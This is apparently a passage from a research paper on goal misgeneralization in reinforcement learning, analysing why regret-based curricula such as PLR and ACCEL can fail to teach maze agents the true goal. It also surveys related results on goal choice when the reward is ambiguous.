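For example, with $d=10$ and $\Delta=1$, the switch comes after about 650 episodes when $\alpha=0.1$ and after about 117,000 when $\alpha=0.001$. On this account, making the revealing levels rare delays learning the right goal but doesn't prevent it, which fits the slow improvement in Cheese on a Dish. However, ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, and the experiment tests the predicted stages, not this formula for rare levels.

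### When the adversary misses the revealing levels

Goal misgeneralization worsens a problem that Mead and colleagues pointed out, which is that regret estimates tend to be too low on levels where the agent has never had a good run. If the mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese on a certain level, its estimated regret on that level is 0, although the true regret is close to 1. The more reliably the agent pursues the proxy, the less likely it is to have the lucky run that would reveal the error.

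Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar explanation for ACCEL's poor result in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce on revealing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance, and the estimate is too low. This seems to have harmed ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL has more freedom to copy levels.

The size of $\Delta$ may add to the difficulty. An agent that collects too many keys often still opens the chests, but later. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 20 steps lowers the value of a chest by 2%, unless the agent runs out of time.

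A second weakness of regret-based methods is that they can only choose among levels they have encountered. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that can pick any level in $\Theta$, but PLR picks from levels the generator has already produced. If 0.001% of generated levels are revealing, PLR would encounter only about 30 of them in a full training run, assuming each parallel copy of the environment gets one new level per batch. If none are revealing, PLR finds none, and neither does ACCEL with restricted edits. The prior therefore still limits these methods in practice, even though their objective doesn't depend on it.

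Better edits remove this limit. When ACCEL could move the cheese to a random square, it filled its store with revealing levels and trained successful agents even at a share of zero. The designer doesn't need to know that the corner is the proxy, but does need to let the edits move the cheese.

### When the agent can't tell the levels apart

Theorem 2 relies on the agent seeing which level it is in. Suppose the cheese is either in the corner or on a shelf, and the mouse can't see which and has time to visit only one. If the cheese is on the shelf with probability 0.001, going to the corner is the best policy for the true goal. On a shelf level, a mouse with the true goal therefore misses the cheese because of its prior, but it behaves exactly like a mouse that has learned the wrong goal.

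Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5 on both levels. If the cheese is always on the shelf after training, this mouse gets it half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers such cases by adding a gap to the guarantee:

$$g=\min_\pi\max_\theta\text{regret}_\theta(\pi)-\min_\pi\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\text{deployment}}\big[\text{regret}_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

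An approximate minimax-regret policy is then within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best expected return after training. In the shelf example, $g=0.5-0=0.5$, and the coin toss falls short of the best expected return by exactly 0.5.

The gap can be large even for levels the agent sees fully. If $\Theta$ also includes the two T-shaped mazes described earlier, their irreducible regret makes the guarantee empty, and a policy under which the mouse ignores visible cheese can still be a minimax-regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues. It would help in mazes where the mouse can see the cheese, but not with the shelf.

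### When training has no revealing levels

If $\Theta$ contains no revealing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and one that pursues the true goal perfectly both achieve $V^\star_\theta$ on every level. They have the same value vector, so every decision rule that uses only value vectors ranks them equally.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about training methods. It assumes two goals have the same optimal policies on every training level, but on some other level every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly at the first. An agent that skilfully pursues the second goal everywhere also behaves optimally for the first goal in training, so a method that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one.

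More levels help only if the reward on them is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on revealing levels, but note that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases like these. If the program that scores the mouse mistakenly rewards it for reaching an empty corner, training with a regret-seeking adversary will teach it to go there.

When the reward is consistent with more than one goal, something else must determine which goal the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice the agents had never faced. The agents chose systematically. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a model that gave each object a single score for each agent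 correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Training order also mattered. Agents often kept a preference from their first target after training on a second one that lacked the preferred feature. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping their order could significantly change the agent's final preference.
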